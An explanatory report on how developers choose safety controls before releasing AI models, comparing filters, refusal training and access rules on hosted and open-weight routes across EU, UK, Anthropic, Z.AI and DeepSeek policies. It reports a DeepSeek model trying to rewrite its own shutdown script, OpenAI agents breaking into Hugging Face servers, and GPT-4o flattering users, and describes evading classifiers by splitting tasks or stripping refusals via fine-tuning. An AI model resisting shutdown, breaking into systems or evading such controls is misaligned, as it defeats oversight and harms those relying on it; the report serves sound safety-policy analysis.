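# Choosing safety controls for AI systems before deployment: the criteria and whether they can be met

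## Safety controls, routes of access and the four criteria

A safety control is a measure for keeping an AI system from causing or enabling harm. Some controls are built into the model, such as training that makes it decline certain requests. Others are outside the model, such as a program that blocks dangerous answers or a rule about who may open an account. The developer has to choose among them before releasing the model, and sometimes a regulator has a say. Most of the research concerns people who deliberately misuse a model to help build a chemical or biological weapon, attack computer networks, or make sexual images of real people without their consent.

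The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft of voluntary guidelines, sets out the decision roughly as follows. The developer puts controls in place in proportion to the risk and collects evidence that they work before relying on them. It then estimates the risk that remains with those controls and the kind of access it plans to give. If that risk is too high, it can add controls, release the model to fewer people, or wait. The guidelines also suggest a safety margin, which is extra strictness to allow for testing errors and controls that later weaken. Attackers keep learning after release, so a model that only just passes when the decision is made may not pass some months later.

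### Where controls act

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 "mitigations", defined as actions that reduce the likelihood or impact of a risk, from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. It sorted all but 16 of them into four categories and 23 subcategories. The total overstates the choice that a developer faces, partly because similar ideas recur across the documents. The two largest subcategories, testing and auditing (127 entries) and risk management (125), are also mostly ways of finding and handling risks within an organisation, and do not in themselves stop anyone from misusing a model. Many entries did not indicate which risk they addressed.

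Grouping controls by where they act gives a shorter list. The earliest point is the training data. A developer can remove material on, say, weapons before training begins, so that the model never learns it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, points out that this is difficult because the same research on pathogens that could help an attacker also helps a model assist with vaccines, and because a model may piece together a dangerous ability from material that looked harmless.

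Developers can also train a model to refuse harmful requests. In refusal training, they show the model examples of such requests and suitable ways to decline them, or reward it for declining. According to the Forum, current methods change the model's surface behaviour but leave its underlying abilities unchanged. This is why jailbreaks exist. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's controls, often by rewording or disguising a request the model would otherwise refuse.

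Filters work outside the model. The usual kind is a classifier, a program that screens the model's inputs or outputs and blocks or reroutes whatever it flags. Before these other controls apply, access rules determine who can use the model. They include identity checks, special versions for approved researchers, and staged access, in which the developer opens the model to vetted users first and to others later. The strictest access rule is to withhold the model entirely. Upkeep after release includes watching for misuse, closing accounts, retraining a classifier when somebody finds a way around it, and withdrawing a model that turns out to be worse than it appeared in testing.

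The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sorts these controls into three groups, as part of a five-step process for evaluating them. "System safeguards" keep people who can already use the system from getting harmful behaviour out of it. "Access safeguards" keep people from using it at all. "Maintenance safeguards" keep the other two working over time. Filtered data, refusal training and classifiers would all go in the first group, which makes it broad, but the division usefully treats upkeep as a control that a developer must plan before release. It leaves out one type that the Frontier Model Forum includes, which is help for defenders elsewhere, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Unlike nearly everything else on the list, that kind of protection does not depend on how anyone gets hold of the model.

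### Who can switch the control off

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has them can run the model and change it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, code and training data are all public. Three routes of access matter most for choosing controls, and they differ in who can switch the control off.

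On the first route, the model is hosted on its provider's computers, and people reach it through an app or an API, a connection that lets other programs send it requests. Users send text and get text back. They may find a jailbreak, but the provider keeps the filter, the account system and the weights, and only the provider can turn off the controls.

On the second route, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model. Whoever downloads it decides what runs alongside it, so they can leave out the filter. They can also tamper with the model, which means changing its weights or internal workings to remove controls or add harmful abilities. A common way to do this is fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.

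The remaining route is fine-tuning by a third party, someone other than the developer. A person who fine-tunes downloaded weights has full control of the model, as before. But some providers also offer fine-tuning as a service, where the customer supplies the data and the provider does the training and keeps the weights, so the two share control. The provider can screen the data, test the model before and after training, and keep its filters running, but the data may still weaken the model's refusals. For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, warn against drawing too sharp a line between hosted and downloadable models. They add that fine-tuning can weaken refusals even when the customer means no harm and the data looks ordinary.

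The table puts the same question to each type of control.

| Control | Hosted model, used through an API | Model fine-tuned on the provider's service | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Nobody, though a user can supply missing information in a prompt | The customer, by teaching some of it back, if the provider's screening lets the data through | The holder, by teaching it back |
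| Refusal training | The provider; users can look for jailbreaks | The customer's data can weaken it | The holder |
| Input and output filters | The provider | The provider | The holder |
| Access rules | The provider | The provider | They lapse for every copy already downloaded |
| Upkeep | The provider | The provider | The holder, by ignoring new versions |

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases that illustrate the last row. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that had more than three million downloads a month when the paper was written. If that model had shown the same fault,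 OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but copies already downloaded would not have changed.

Downloading a model does not give every user power over every control, however. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, though determined people can find a copy elsewhere. The largest open-weight models also take considerable computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk from those models to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. They also note that a control has to be removed only once, which seems to me too easily overlooked in such estimates. A skilled team can strip the controls from a model and publish the result, and people who could never have done the work can then download it. Since copies also cross borders, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on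 Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats managing open-weight risks as a matter of mutual interest.

### Four criteria

Knowing who holds the switch does not settle whether a control is worth having. Four criteria help with that.

Effectiveness is how much of the targeted harm a control prevents while it is in force, including when people try to defeat it. The test is what a determined person can still get the model to do with the control running.

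Enforceability is whether someone can keep the control switched on, notice if it is breached or stops applying, and respond.

Durability is how long a control keeps working as attacks improve, people modify the model and copies spread.

Side effects are the harm a control does to people with no bad intentions, by limiting legitimate use or research, or by reducing privacy, competition or safety elsewhere.

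No standard list of criteria for judging safety controls exists, and the sources use different ones. According to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, the field has no agreed way to judge whether such controls are effective or how they compare. GovAI asks for comparable figures on robustness and on false positives (harmless requests that a control blocks or reroutes), for reassessment as new findings emerge, and for access that preserves legitimate science. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, offer lawmakers seven factors, including whether enforcement is feasible, how a measure affects the concentration of power, and how imprecise it becomes when it acts many steps before the harm. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27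 measures to address a gap in knowledge about the effectiveness and feasibility of such measures. The U.S. guidelines mention financial costs and losses of transparency, researcher access and user privacy.

The four criteria cover what these lists have in common, but not everything on them. For instance, Curl and Rozenshtein also ask whether regulation is the right tool at all, which is more about the lawmaker's options than about any one control.

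Effectiveness, or how well a control works now, is easy to confuse with durability, or how well it will keep working. A filter may stop every known jailbreak on the day of release and fail a month later because someone has published a new one. The AI Security Institute recommends regular reassessment for this reason.

Enforceability depends on who has the power to make a control take effect. Meta's licence for its open-weight models prohibited military use, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports allegations of such use. The terms remained in force on paper but offered little practical protection once the weights were public. By contrast, the provider of a hosted model can keep a crude word filter running for as long as it likes, though users can get past it by choosing other words. Filtered training data can go on limiting a model without anyone enforcing it. It cannot be switched off, although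 someone with the weights may be able to teach the model what it lacks.

### One output filter on two routes

Suppose a developer trains a classifier to check a model's answers for help with biological weapons. As the Frontier Model Forum describes such filters, the developer writes rules for what is and isn't permitted, produces examples of both, and trains a smaller language model on them. The smaller model then scores each answer by how likely it is to break the rules. It can do this while the main model is still writing, and stop the answer partway. The developer also has to choose the score at which blocking begins. A lower threshold blocks more harmful answers but also more harmless ones.

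Content filters can be quite effective on a hosted model. Bengio and colleagues call them very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but note that some attacks get through. According to the Forum, classifiers that rely on a prompted language model are weak against users who divide a harmful task into steps that each look innocent, or who spread the steps over several accounts. A classifier that sees one answer at a time then has little evidence of the harmful task.

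The hosted route is strongest on enforceability because every answer passes through the provider's computers, so no user can remove the filter. The provider can also keep records, send doubtful cases to human reviewers, and close the accounts of people who keep trying to get past it. But this holds only where the provider actually runs the filter. GovAI notes that a company may offer one model with different controls on different platforms and at different levels of access, and recommends judging each arrangement separately.

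The filter's durability on this route depends on the provider, which can retrain the classifier as new jailbreaks appear and deploy the new version to all users at once. If the provider stops doing this, the filter will become less effective. The side effects fall on ordinary users. A biologist whose question about a vaccine is too close to the forbidden area gets no answer, everyone waits a little longer, and human review means that strangers may read private conversations. Approved access for researchers can reduce the number of legitimate questions that are refused, but it requires more identity checks.

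Now suppose that the developer publishes the weights and includes the same classifier in the download. The classifier works as well as before for anyone who leaves it running, but it doesn't stop someone who wants help with a weapon, because that person can choose not to run it. Casper and colleagues call such filters trivial to disable, and *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) says they cannot constrain malicious users of open-weight models. Tse and colleagues accept the point about malicious users but still see some value in including the filter, because it prevents accidents, deters people with little skill, and gives other companies something to build on.

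Once the model can be downloaded, its original developer can no longer keep the filter on, detect its removal or respond. But a company that downloads the model and builds a chatbot on it becomes a provider itself, and can run the filter on its own servers, where its customers cannot switch it off. Enforceability therefore depends on who operates each copy. The filter gives good protection against the customers of a careful company, but none against a person running the model at home.

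Durability suffers in a similar way. The developer can release a better classifier, but only users who choose to install it will have it, and an attacker can test the old one in private for as long as they need. The side effects are much smaller, because a biologist who runs into a false positive can turn the filter off and carry on, and conversations can stay on the laboratory's own computers. An attacker can also turn the filter off, however, which makes it useless against them.

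## What laws, codes and company policies ask of a control

Governments and AI developers have begun to write down the conditions a control must meet before a model is released. Their documents show which of the four criteria people apply in practice, but not whether the controls work. Requiring a filter to withstand jailbreaks does not establish that it can, and a company may satisfy every condition in its own policy because it set the conditions low.

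### Conditions for release in the EU

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, puts extra duties on companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models, which it classes as posing "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice published in 2025, sets out one way to fulfil those duties. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that this could change, because the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, and hundreds of models may pass that mark within a few years.

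Under Measure 4.1, each signatory decides how much risk is acceptable. For each type of risk, it defines a series of measurable levels, based mainly on what the model can do. At least one level must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory then explains how it will use the levels to decide whether the risk is acceptable and why it chose that approach, and the Commission checks its reasoning.

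The measure also requires a safety margin. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its classifier keeps the risk of help with biological weapons just below the company's limit. That would not be enough, because the company must allow for the possibility that its testers missed some of what the model can do, or that the model becomes more capable after the tests. It must also allow for people getting around the classifier or switching it off. Because of this last requirement, the company has to consider durability before release, and also enforceability, since only some users are in a position to switch a classifier off. The chapter gives no figure for the margin, which only has to be "appropriate" for the risk.

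Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may go ahead only if it has found the risks acceptable. If it has not, or if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable, it must add controls and repeat the assessment. Where necessary, it must also restrict the model, keep it off the market, withdraw it or recall it. These remedies suit a hosted model, but for an open-weight model they are useful only if applied before the weights are downloaded.

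Measure 5.1 requires controls to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaks and fine-tuning attacks. The company must also take into account how it plans to release and distribute the model, so the same output filter could satisfy the measure on the provider's own servers but fail it in a downloadable model. The measure lists controls that a company might use, including filtered training data, refusal training, input and output filters, and staged access, which includes withholding the weights at first. It does not rank them or define how much resistance is sufficient.

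Signatories have to support their judgement in a report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models. For each model, they describe the controls, how these meet Measure 5.1, and their limitations. They also compare the risk with the controls in place to the risk from a model whose full abilities testers have drawn out. This comparison is the part of the report closest to a measurement of effectiveness, but it depends on how hard the testers tried to draw out those abilities.

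The report must also identify foreseeable conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, or a serious incident undermines the case, the company must update the report. For its most capable models, it must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when a model hasn't changed.

The code pays less attention to side effects. In an introductory principle, signatories recognise the value of precise methods, such as ones that reduce biosecurity risks without unduly reducing useful biomedical abilities. But Measure 5.1 sets no limit on false positives, so a company could meet it with a filter that turns away many legitimate biologists.

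The Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's duties on these companies since August 2026. When the code came out, its lead drafters thought the AI Office would need many more people for the job. They recommended a safety unit of 100 staff, with higher pay and faster recruitment for technical experts. Under the chapter, the company normally decides whether to release a model, and the Office examines the decision afterwards rather than licensing the release. A signatory must provide its report by the time the model goes on the market, but one that the Office considers to be acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report and deliver the full one up to 15 business days later.

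### From a stated requirement to a decision

A requirement such as "sufficiently robust" needs a definition that a tester can check. The UK's AI Security Institute has no regulation to enforce, but its five-step process for evaluating controls against misuse is a practical way to produce one.

The developer begins by stating a requirement. A usage policy might forbid people to carry out cyberattacks with the model. The Institute recommends turning this instruction to users into a requirement that the controls prevent them from using the model for such attacks. The developer should also name the attackers it has in mind and state its assumptions, which help show whether the controls can be enforced. A developer that relies on its filter always running has to say so, and anyone can then see that the assumption fails once the weights are public.

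Next, the developer lists the controls it plans to use, including those that maintain the others over time. It then gathers evidence that they are good enough. Some of this evidence comes from red-teaming, in which specialists try to defeat the controls one at a time or all together. The developer can also run existing collections of test requests or use AI to search for weaknesses. The Institute considers it important that outsiders gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.

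The fourth step is to plan regular reassessments. Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan justify claiming that the controls meet the requirement and will continue to meet it. The Institute recommends showing this justification to relevant third parties for criticism, and sees value in publishing a version without sensitive details.

Following the steps in order keeps a developer from writing its requirement after seeing the test results, when it could choose one that its controls already meet. But the process has no step for counting the harmless requests that a control blocks, so a developer could follow all five steps and learn little about side effects.

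### What a company will promise on its own

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy committed the company to introducing stricter controls if a model reached a certain level of ability, for example in helping to make biological weapons. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and some companies later introduced their own classifiers for bioweapons.

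In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy as version 3.0, which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The earlier version committed Anthropic to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did.

One of the three reasons Anthropic gives for the change is that the thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The company applied the stricter controls as a precaution, but found that it could not make a strong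 case for others to do the same while it was uncertain about the risk. The same ambiguity is a problem for the EU code, because Measure 4.1 depends on levels of risk that a company can measure.

The second reason is that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and had come to put competitiveness first. The third is that the strictest controls may be more than any single company can achieve. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, a research institute, on protecting model weights from theft. RAND called the report's highest security level, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible" and said that reaching it would likely require help from national security agencies.

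Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 2026, presents this as a collective action problem. If one developer pauses to build better controls while the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the cautious developer loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. This argument is dangerous because every developer can use it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* expresses concern that other companies will treat the new version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, GovAI thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company will not follow.

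Anthropic's policy sets two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one applies to a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. For such models, Anthropic plans to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the first ones it used for this purpose, exempt trusted users from them, and continue looking for jailbreaks. For the industry as a whole, the policy recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require controls that are "reliably, sustainably" hard to get around, a standard that covers both effectiveness and durability. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

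The higher threshold concerns models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. The industry recommendation is stricter here: even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. Anthropic itself plans to apply controls at least as strong as those at the lower threshold to more kinds of use, and to share policy ideas for detecting such threats early. It doesn't repeat its expectation of meeting the industry standard, so it has committed to less than the recommendations call for. Anthropic also makes commitments that apply when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations too.

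Any voluntary policy is hard to enforce, because the company that must obey the rules can also rewrite them. Anthropic issued four further versions of its policy between April and July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to two capability thresholds since the previous report, including the one for new chemical and biological weapons. An earlier change, recorded in Anthropic's history of the policy, affected protection against the theft of model weights. In May 2025, the month Anthropic first applied its stricter controls, it amended a footnote so that the matching security standard no longer covered sophisticated insiders. The footnote had previously explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Such changes may be reasonable, and Anthropic publishes them, but compliance has to be judged separately for each version.

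Anthropic now publishes goals and grades its own progress instead of making fixed commitments on future controls. In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers, by January 2027, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* marks the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after Anthropic compared an automated attack system with bug bounties run between April and September. If the comparison is sound, the company can find more of the flaws in its classifiers before attackers do. But Anthropic set the goal, ran the comparison and declared the result itself. More generally, GovAI welcomes the added transparency but notes that it still relies largely on self-reporting. The policy does provide for outside experts to review Anthropic's risk reports in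 certain circumstances.

A company can also go beyond its written policy. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 to better protect its model weights and improve its standards for model behavior. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident prompted the decision and that the delay might be extended. This is some evidence that a developer can slow down without waiting for its competitors, at least for some weeks.

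### Separate decisions for weights and hosted access

Most of Anthropic's controls assume that the company runs the model. In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, and the developer Z.AI published a framework for open-weight models, which assumes that the developer does not run the model. In it, Tse and colleagues go through the usual steps of risk management, identify those that rely on the developer's continuing control, and look for replacements.

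Their main conclusion is that an open-weight model should count as too dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one. They base the threshold on four factors: where people will run the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how well society can withstand the harm. A model crosses the threshold when the first three factors together could cause more harm than society can withstand, which is a judgement made without a formula. Publishing the weights makes the first two factors worse even if the model's abilities stay the same, because people can run the model unsupervised and every type of attacker gets it at once.

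Testing also differs for open-weight models. An evaluator can test a hosted model as the provider intends to run it, with its filters and refusal training in place. For an open-weight model, Tse and colleagues want evaluators to estimate what a well-resourced group could make it do after fine-tuning. They recommend giving evaluators full access to the weights, because testing a model only through its inputs and outputs can show some of what it can do but cannot establish the worst case.

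The results place a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights if the risk remains broadly acceptable for both the original model and modified versions. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release. In the red zone, it suspends the release. The paper gives Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI released the weights only after the safety evaluations were complete. Staging gives the developer time to find problems, but it doesn't make a control last longer once the weights are public.

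Openness also counts in a model's favour in this framework. Defenders can run a downloaded model on their own computers and adapt it, which may make society better able to withstand attacks. The thresholds could then rise over time. The framework also includes marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds beyond what other models and tools already allow. A model adds little risk if it only repeats what people can easily get elsewhere, so models well below the frontier need lighter treatment.

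DeepSeek, a Chinese developer known for its open-weight models, adopted a similar approach a few weeks later. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page policy summary that sets its first conditions for withholding the weights of its most capable models. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company will decide separately whether to offer a model through its website and API and whether to publish the weights, so a model approved for the website and API will still need approval before its weights are published.

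DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over the AI. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek classifies a model separately in each area, without relying on its overall ranking. A model with mediocre general scores can therefore face the strictest conditions if it is unusually good at, say, cyberattacks.

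DeepSeek sorts its models into three levels. An L1 model is weaker in the relevant area than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish it under standard procedures. An L2 model equals or surpasses the best open-weight model but falls short of the leading closed ones. DeepSeek must then analyse how close it comes to the company's red lines, put controls in place, test it without filters, consider releasing it in stages, and get approval from an ethics committee of at least seven members. An L3 model matches or exceeds the leading closed models in any of the areas. DeepSeek may publish its weights only if the company has documented a safety margin. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) defines this margin as the distance between the risk that remains after controls and the level the company considers unacceptable. If DeepSeek can't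 show a margin, it may delay the release, substitute another version or limit some of the model's abilities, according to Inc. Russia. It may still offer the model through its API.

DeepSeek tests its models without filters because the filters on its servers aren't included when someone downloads a model. In earlier tests by Concordia AI, ChinaTechNews reports, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. This was one behaviour in one evaluation, with no malicious user involved, but it suggests that a developer that tested only the hosted version could badly underestimate the risk of the downloadable one.

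However, removing the filters is a weaker test than the one Tse and colleagues recommend. Refusal training stays in place when DeepSeek switches off the filters on its servers, but a person with the weights can remove that training. Testing the model after hostile fine-tuning comes closer to showing what a determined attacker could do than testing it without filters, which shows what an ordinary user could do with the download.

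Comparing a model with others already released also lets the least cautious developer lower the standard for others. If a competitor releases a more dangerous open-weight model, the upper limit of L1 rises, and DeepSeek can then follow standard procedures to publish a model that would have needed its committee's approval a week earlier. This is reasonable for any single release because the ability is already available, but Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up over successive releases even when each one looks acceptable. The European Commission makes a similar comparison, exempting a model from the code's requirements on protecting weights from theft if at least one more capable model is available for download.

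It is too early to know how strictly DeepSeek will apply the policy. In December 2025, Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the company did not appear to have run any safety tests before releasing its V3.2 model. Argumenty i Fakty's *DeepSeek передумала быть открытой?* cites Russian-language accounts of a July 2026 investor meeting at which the founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly called openness an unshakable principle even for the most powerful models. The new policy clearly departs from both positions, but it relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits. Future releases will come with a statement of the risks DeepSeek evaluated and its reasons for publishing. However, ChinaTechNews notes that the company has not promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins, so outsiders may have difficulty checking its decisions.

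### State laws in the United States

Two US states have made part of this voluntary practice compulsory. According to Anthropic, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to write and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. This improves enforceability in one respect, because these developers can no longer choose to have no framework. But a duty to publish a framework is much weaker than a requirement to reach a given level of protection. The legal and voluntary documents may also differ in scope. For example, SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by specific thresholds, while Anthropic uses the term in its ordinary sense and addresses the statutory requirements in a separate document.

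### The documents against the four criteria

In the table, "explicit" means that a document directly addresses the criterion, and "implied" means that the criterion follows from something else the document contains. An explicit entry is not evidence that a control meets the criterion. Side effects are the least settled of the four criteria. Documents that cover them usually cover the benefits of open release or exemptions for trusted users, and seldom the number of harmless requests that a filter blocks.

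| Document | Effectiveness | Enforceability | Durability | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, safety and security chapter | Explicit: robustness under attack | Implied: controls must suit the release strategy | Explicit: safety margin and regular updates | Implied: a principle on preserving useful abilities |
| UK AI Security Institute, five steps | Explicit: evidence that controls meet a stated requirement | Implied: stated assumptions and access controls | Explicit: regular reassessment | Absent |
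| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Explicit: a strong argument against catastrophic misuse | Explicit: detecting violations and acting on them | Explicit: resistance to sustained jailbreaking | Implied: exemptions for trusted users |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | Explicit: worst-case testing | Explicit: identifies controls that end with the download | Explicit: survival of controls after fine-tuning | Explicit: benefits lost by restricting release |
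| DeepSeek policy | Implied: risk remaining after controls | Explicit: separate decisions for weights and API | Implied: safety margin and staged release | Explicit: defensive and research benefits of open weights |

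## How the criteria trade off, in argument and in expert judgement

A developer that follows these rules and policies still has to choose between controls that do well on different criteria. One control may be excellent on the provider's own servers but useless in a downloaded copy of the model, while another is mediocre everywhere. The three calculations below use invented figures to show why no single criterion is enough to decide.

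### Three calculations

The harm that a control prevents depends on how well it works and on how many attackers face it. Suppose a developer offers the same model as a hosted service and as a download. A filter on the hosted version stops 99% of the harm attempted there, but 80% of attackers use a downloaded copy. Only the other 20% face the filter, so it prevents 0.99 × 0.20 = 19.8% of the total harm. If the developer instead filters the training data, and this cuts harm by 60% on both versions, it prevents 60% of the total.

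With these numbers, the output filter is the better choice only if more than about 61% of attackers have to use the hosted version. The developer could also use both controls. Attackers on the hosted version would then face both, and the rest would face only the data filtering. The total stopped would rise to about 68% if the output filter still stopped 99% of what the data filtering let through on the hosted version.

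The calculation treats all attackers alike, which overstates the output filter's benefit. If beginners stay on the hosted version while well-funded groups download the model, the filter stops the people least likely to do serious damage. The calculation also overstates the benefit of data filtering, because someone with the weights may train the model on the missing material and share the result, which would shrink the 60% over time.

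Developers often deal with an imperfect control by adding another. Suppose refusal training and an output filter each miss 10% of harmful requests. If their failures are independent, together they miss 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%. But if the filter fails on exactly the requests that get past refusal training, they still miss 10%. If it fails on half of those requests, they miss 5%.

Attackers push the result towards 10%, because they keep looking for a prompt that gets past both controls. A question disguised as harmless chemistry may evade both the model's refusals and the filter, especially if the developer trained both on similar examples. Someone who downloads the weights can deliberately remove both controls by leaving out the filter and training away the refusals. A second control is more likely to fail independently if it relies on different information. For instance, a company that screens orders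 for synthetic DNA sees what a customer is trying to buy, however the customer phrased the question to a chatbot.

The third calculation is about side effects. Suppose a provider receives a million requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. It therefore blocks 9 or 10 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones, or more than 500 harmless requests for each harmful one. Although the classifier is quite accurate, nearly everything it blocks is harmless because harmful requests are so rare.

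The provider could raise the score at which blocking begins. If that cut the false positive rate to 0.05% and the catch rate to 80%, the classifier would block about 500 harmless requests and stop 8 harmful ones. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much damage one missed harmful request could do. A provider might reasonably accept 5,000 false positives to stop a few requests for help with a pandemic virus, but not to stop a few requests for spam.

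A classifier with a 95% catch rate may also stop far fewer than 95% of attackers, because they can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, someone who makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The provider can limit attempts by closing accounts after several blocked requests, but some of those accounts will belong to biologists whose ordinary work looks suspicious.

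False positives most affect people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. After OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, the model-hosting company used open-weight models to help investigate. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, controls on advanced hosted models such as Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified Hugging Face's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. This single case gives no error rate, but it shows that a false positive can reduce safety.

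### Releases that cannot be undone

A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but it cannot recall them after publishing them. Tse and colleagues describe this asymmetry as one of the defining features of managing open-weight risk. Withholding the weights of a safe model by mistake delays its benefits, but the developer can correct that error by publishing them, which it cannot do if it has mistakenly published a dangerous model. Uncertainty about a model is therefore a stronger reason against publishing it than against hosting it, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before release more important.

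Irreversibility matters in proportion to the harm that might follow, so it doesn't settle the matter alone. It applies equally to a model that could never hurt anyone. Waiting also has drawbacks, because a hospital that cannot send patient records to an outside company, or a school without a reliable internet connection, may be unable to use a hosted model, however carefully its provider runs it.

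Hosted access is not completely reversible either. A provider can close an account but cannot take back the answers the user has already received. Competitors can also collect a hosted model's answers and train their own models on them, a practice called distillation. Distillation may give some of the abilities that a developer withholds to a model that anyone can download.

### The marginal-risk argument

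OpenAI's release of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025 shows the appeal of judging a model by its marginal risk, the danger it adds to what is already available. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, OpenAI tested the model on troubleshooting and practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. The model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, which people could already download, performed about as well.

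The release changed little by that comparison. But the best models in the test, some of them open-weight, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. The release could therefore add little risk even though the models already available were highly capable. Test scores also don't measure how many attacks would happen with and without the model. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

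The fair baseline for judging a new model is the help that attackers can actually get from existing models with their controls running. Working filters on a closed model keep attackers from using some of its abilities. If a developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, attackers may gain a great deal, because they can use those abilities without the filters.

The argument has a deeper problem when every developer uses it. In another example with invented numbers, five developers have equally dangerous models, any one of which would give an attacker all the help a model can offer. Once all five have published their weights, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds no risk beyond the other four. Their marginal risks add up to zero, although together the five models account for the whole danger. A control on any one model also prevents nothing, because attackers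 can use another, so no control that a single developer applies to its own model would qualify if judged this way.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases in risk can also compound. If every release raises total risk by 2%, and each developer accepts increases of up to 3%, every developer stays within its limit, but total risk grows by about 22% after ten releases.

The marginal-risk argument is still right about what one developer can achieve alone, but it fails as a rule for a whole industry. It is better to judge an industry-wide control by what would happen if every developer with a comparable model adopted it. A regulator can apply this test more easily than a company can. A company could instead measure risk against the level at a fixed date, so that competitors' releases don't keep moving the baseline, or limit total risk.

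The developer with the most capable model cannot use the argument, because no equivalent model exists. By withholding the weights, it can prevent unsupervised use of the new abilities until an open-weight model catches up. Casper and colleagues cite research that puts this lag at 6 to 12 months. An *Economist* leader republished by Mint in 2026 similarly estimated that restrictions on the most capable American models would gain months, or a year at most, before Chinese models caught up. A few months may be long enough to fix a known software flaw, but developing and distributing a vaccine could take much longer.

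### What providers can already run

A developer can only choose controls that exist. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated the readiness of 20 mechanisms for governing AI models while they run. Six monitor use, for example by linking requests to an identified account. Seven help to verify claims about a model, for example with cryptographic signatures on its instructions to other programs. The other seven intervene directly, including output filters, usage limits and an off-switch. Some of the 20 are not safety controls, such as records of how much computation each request uses.

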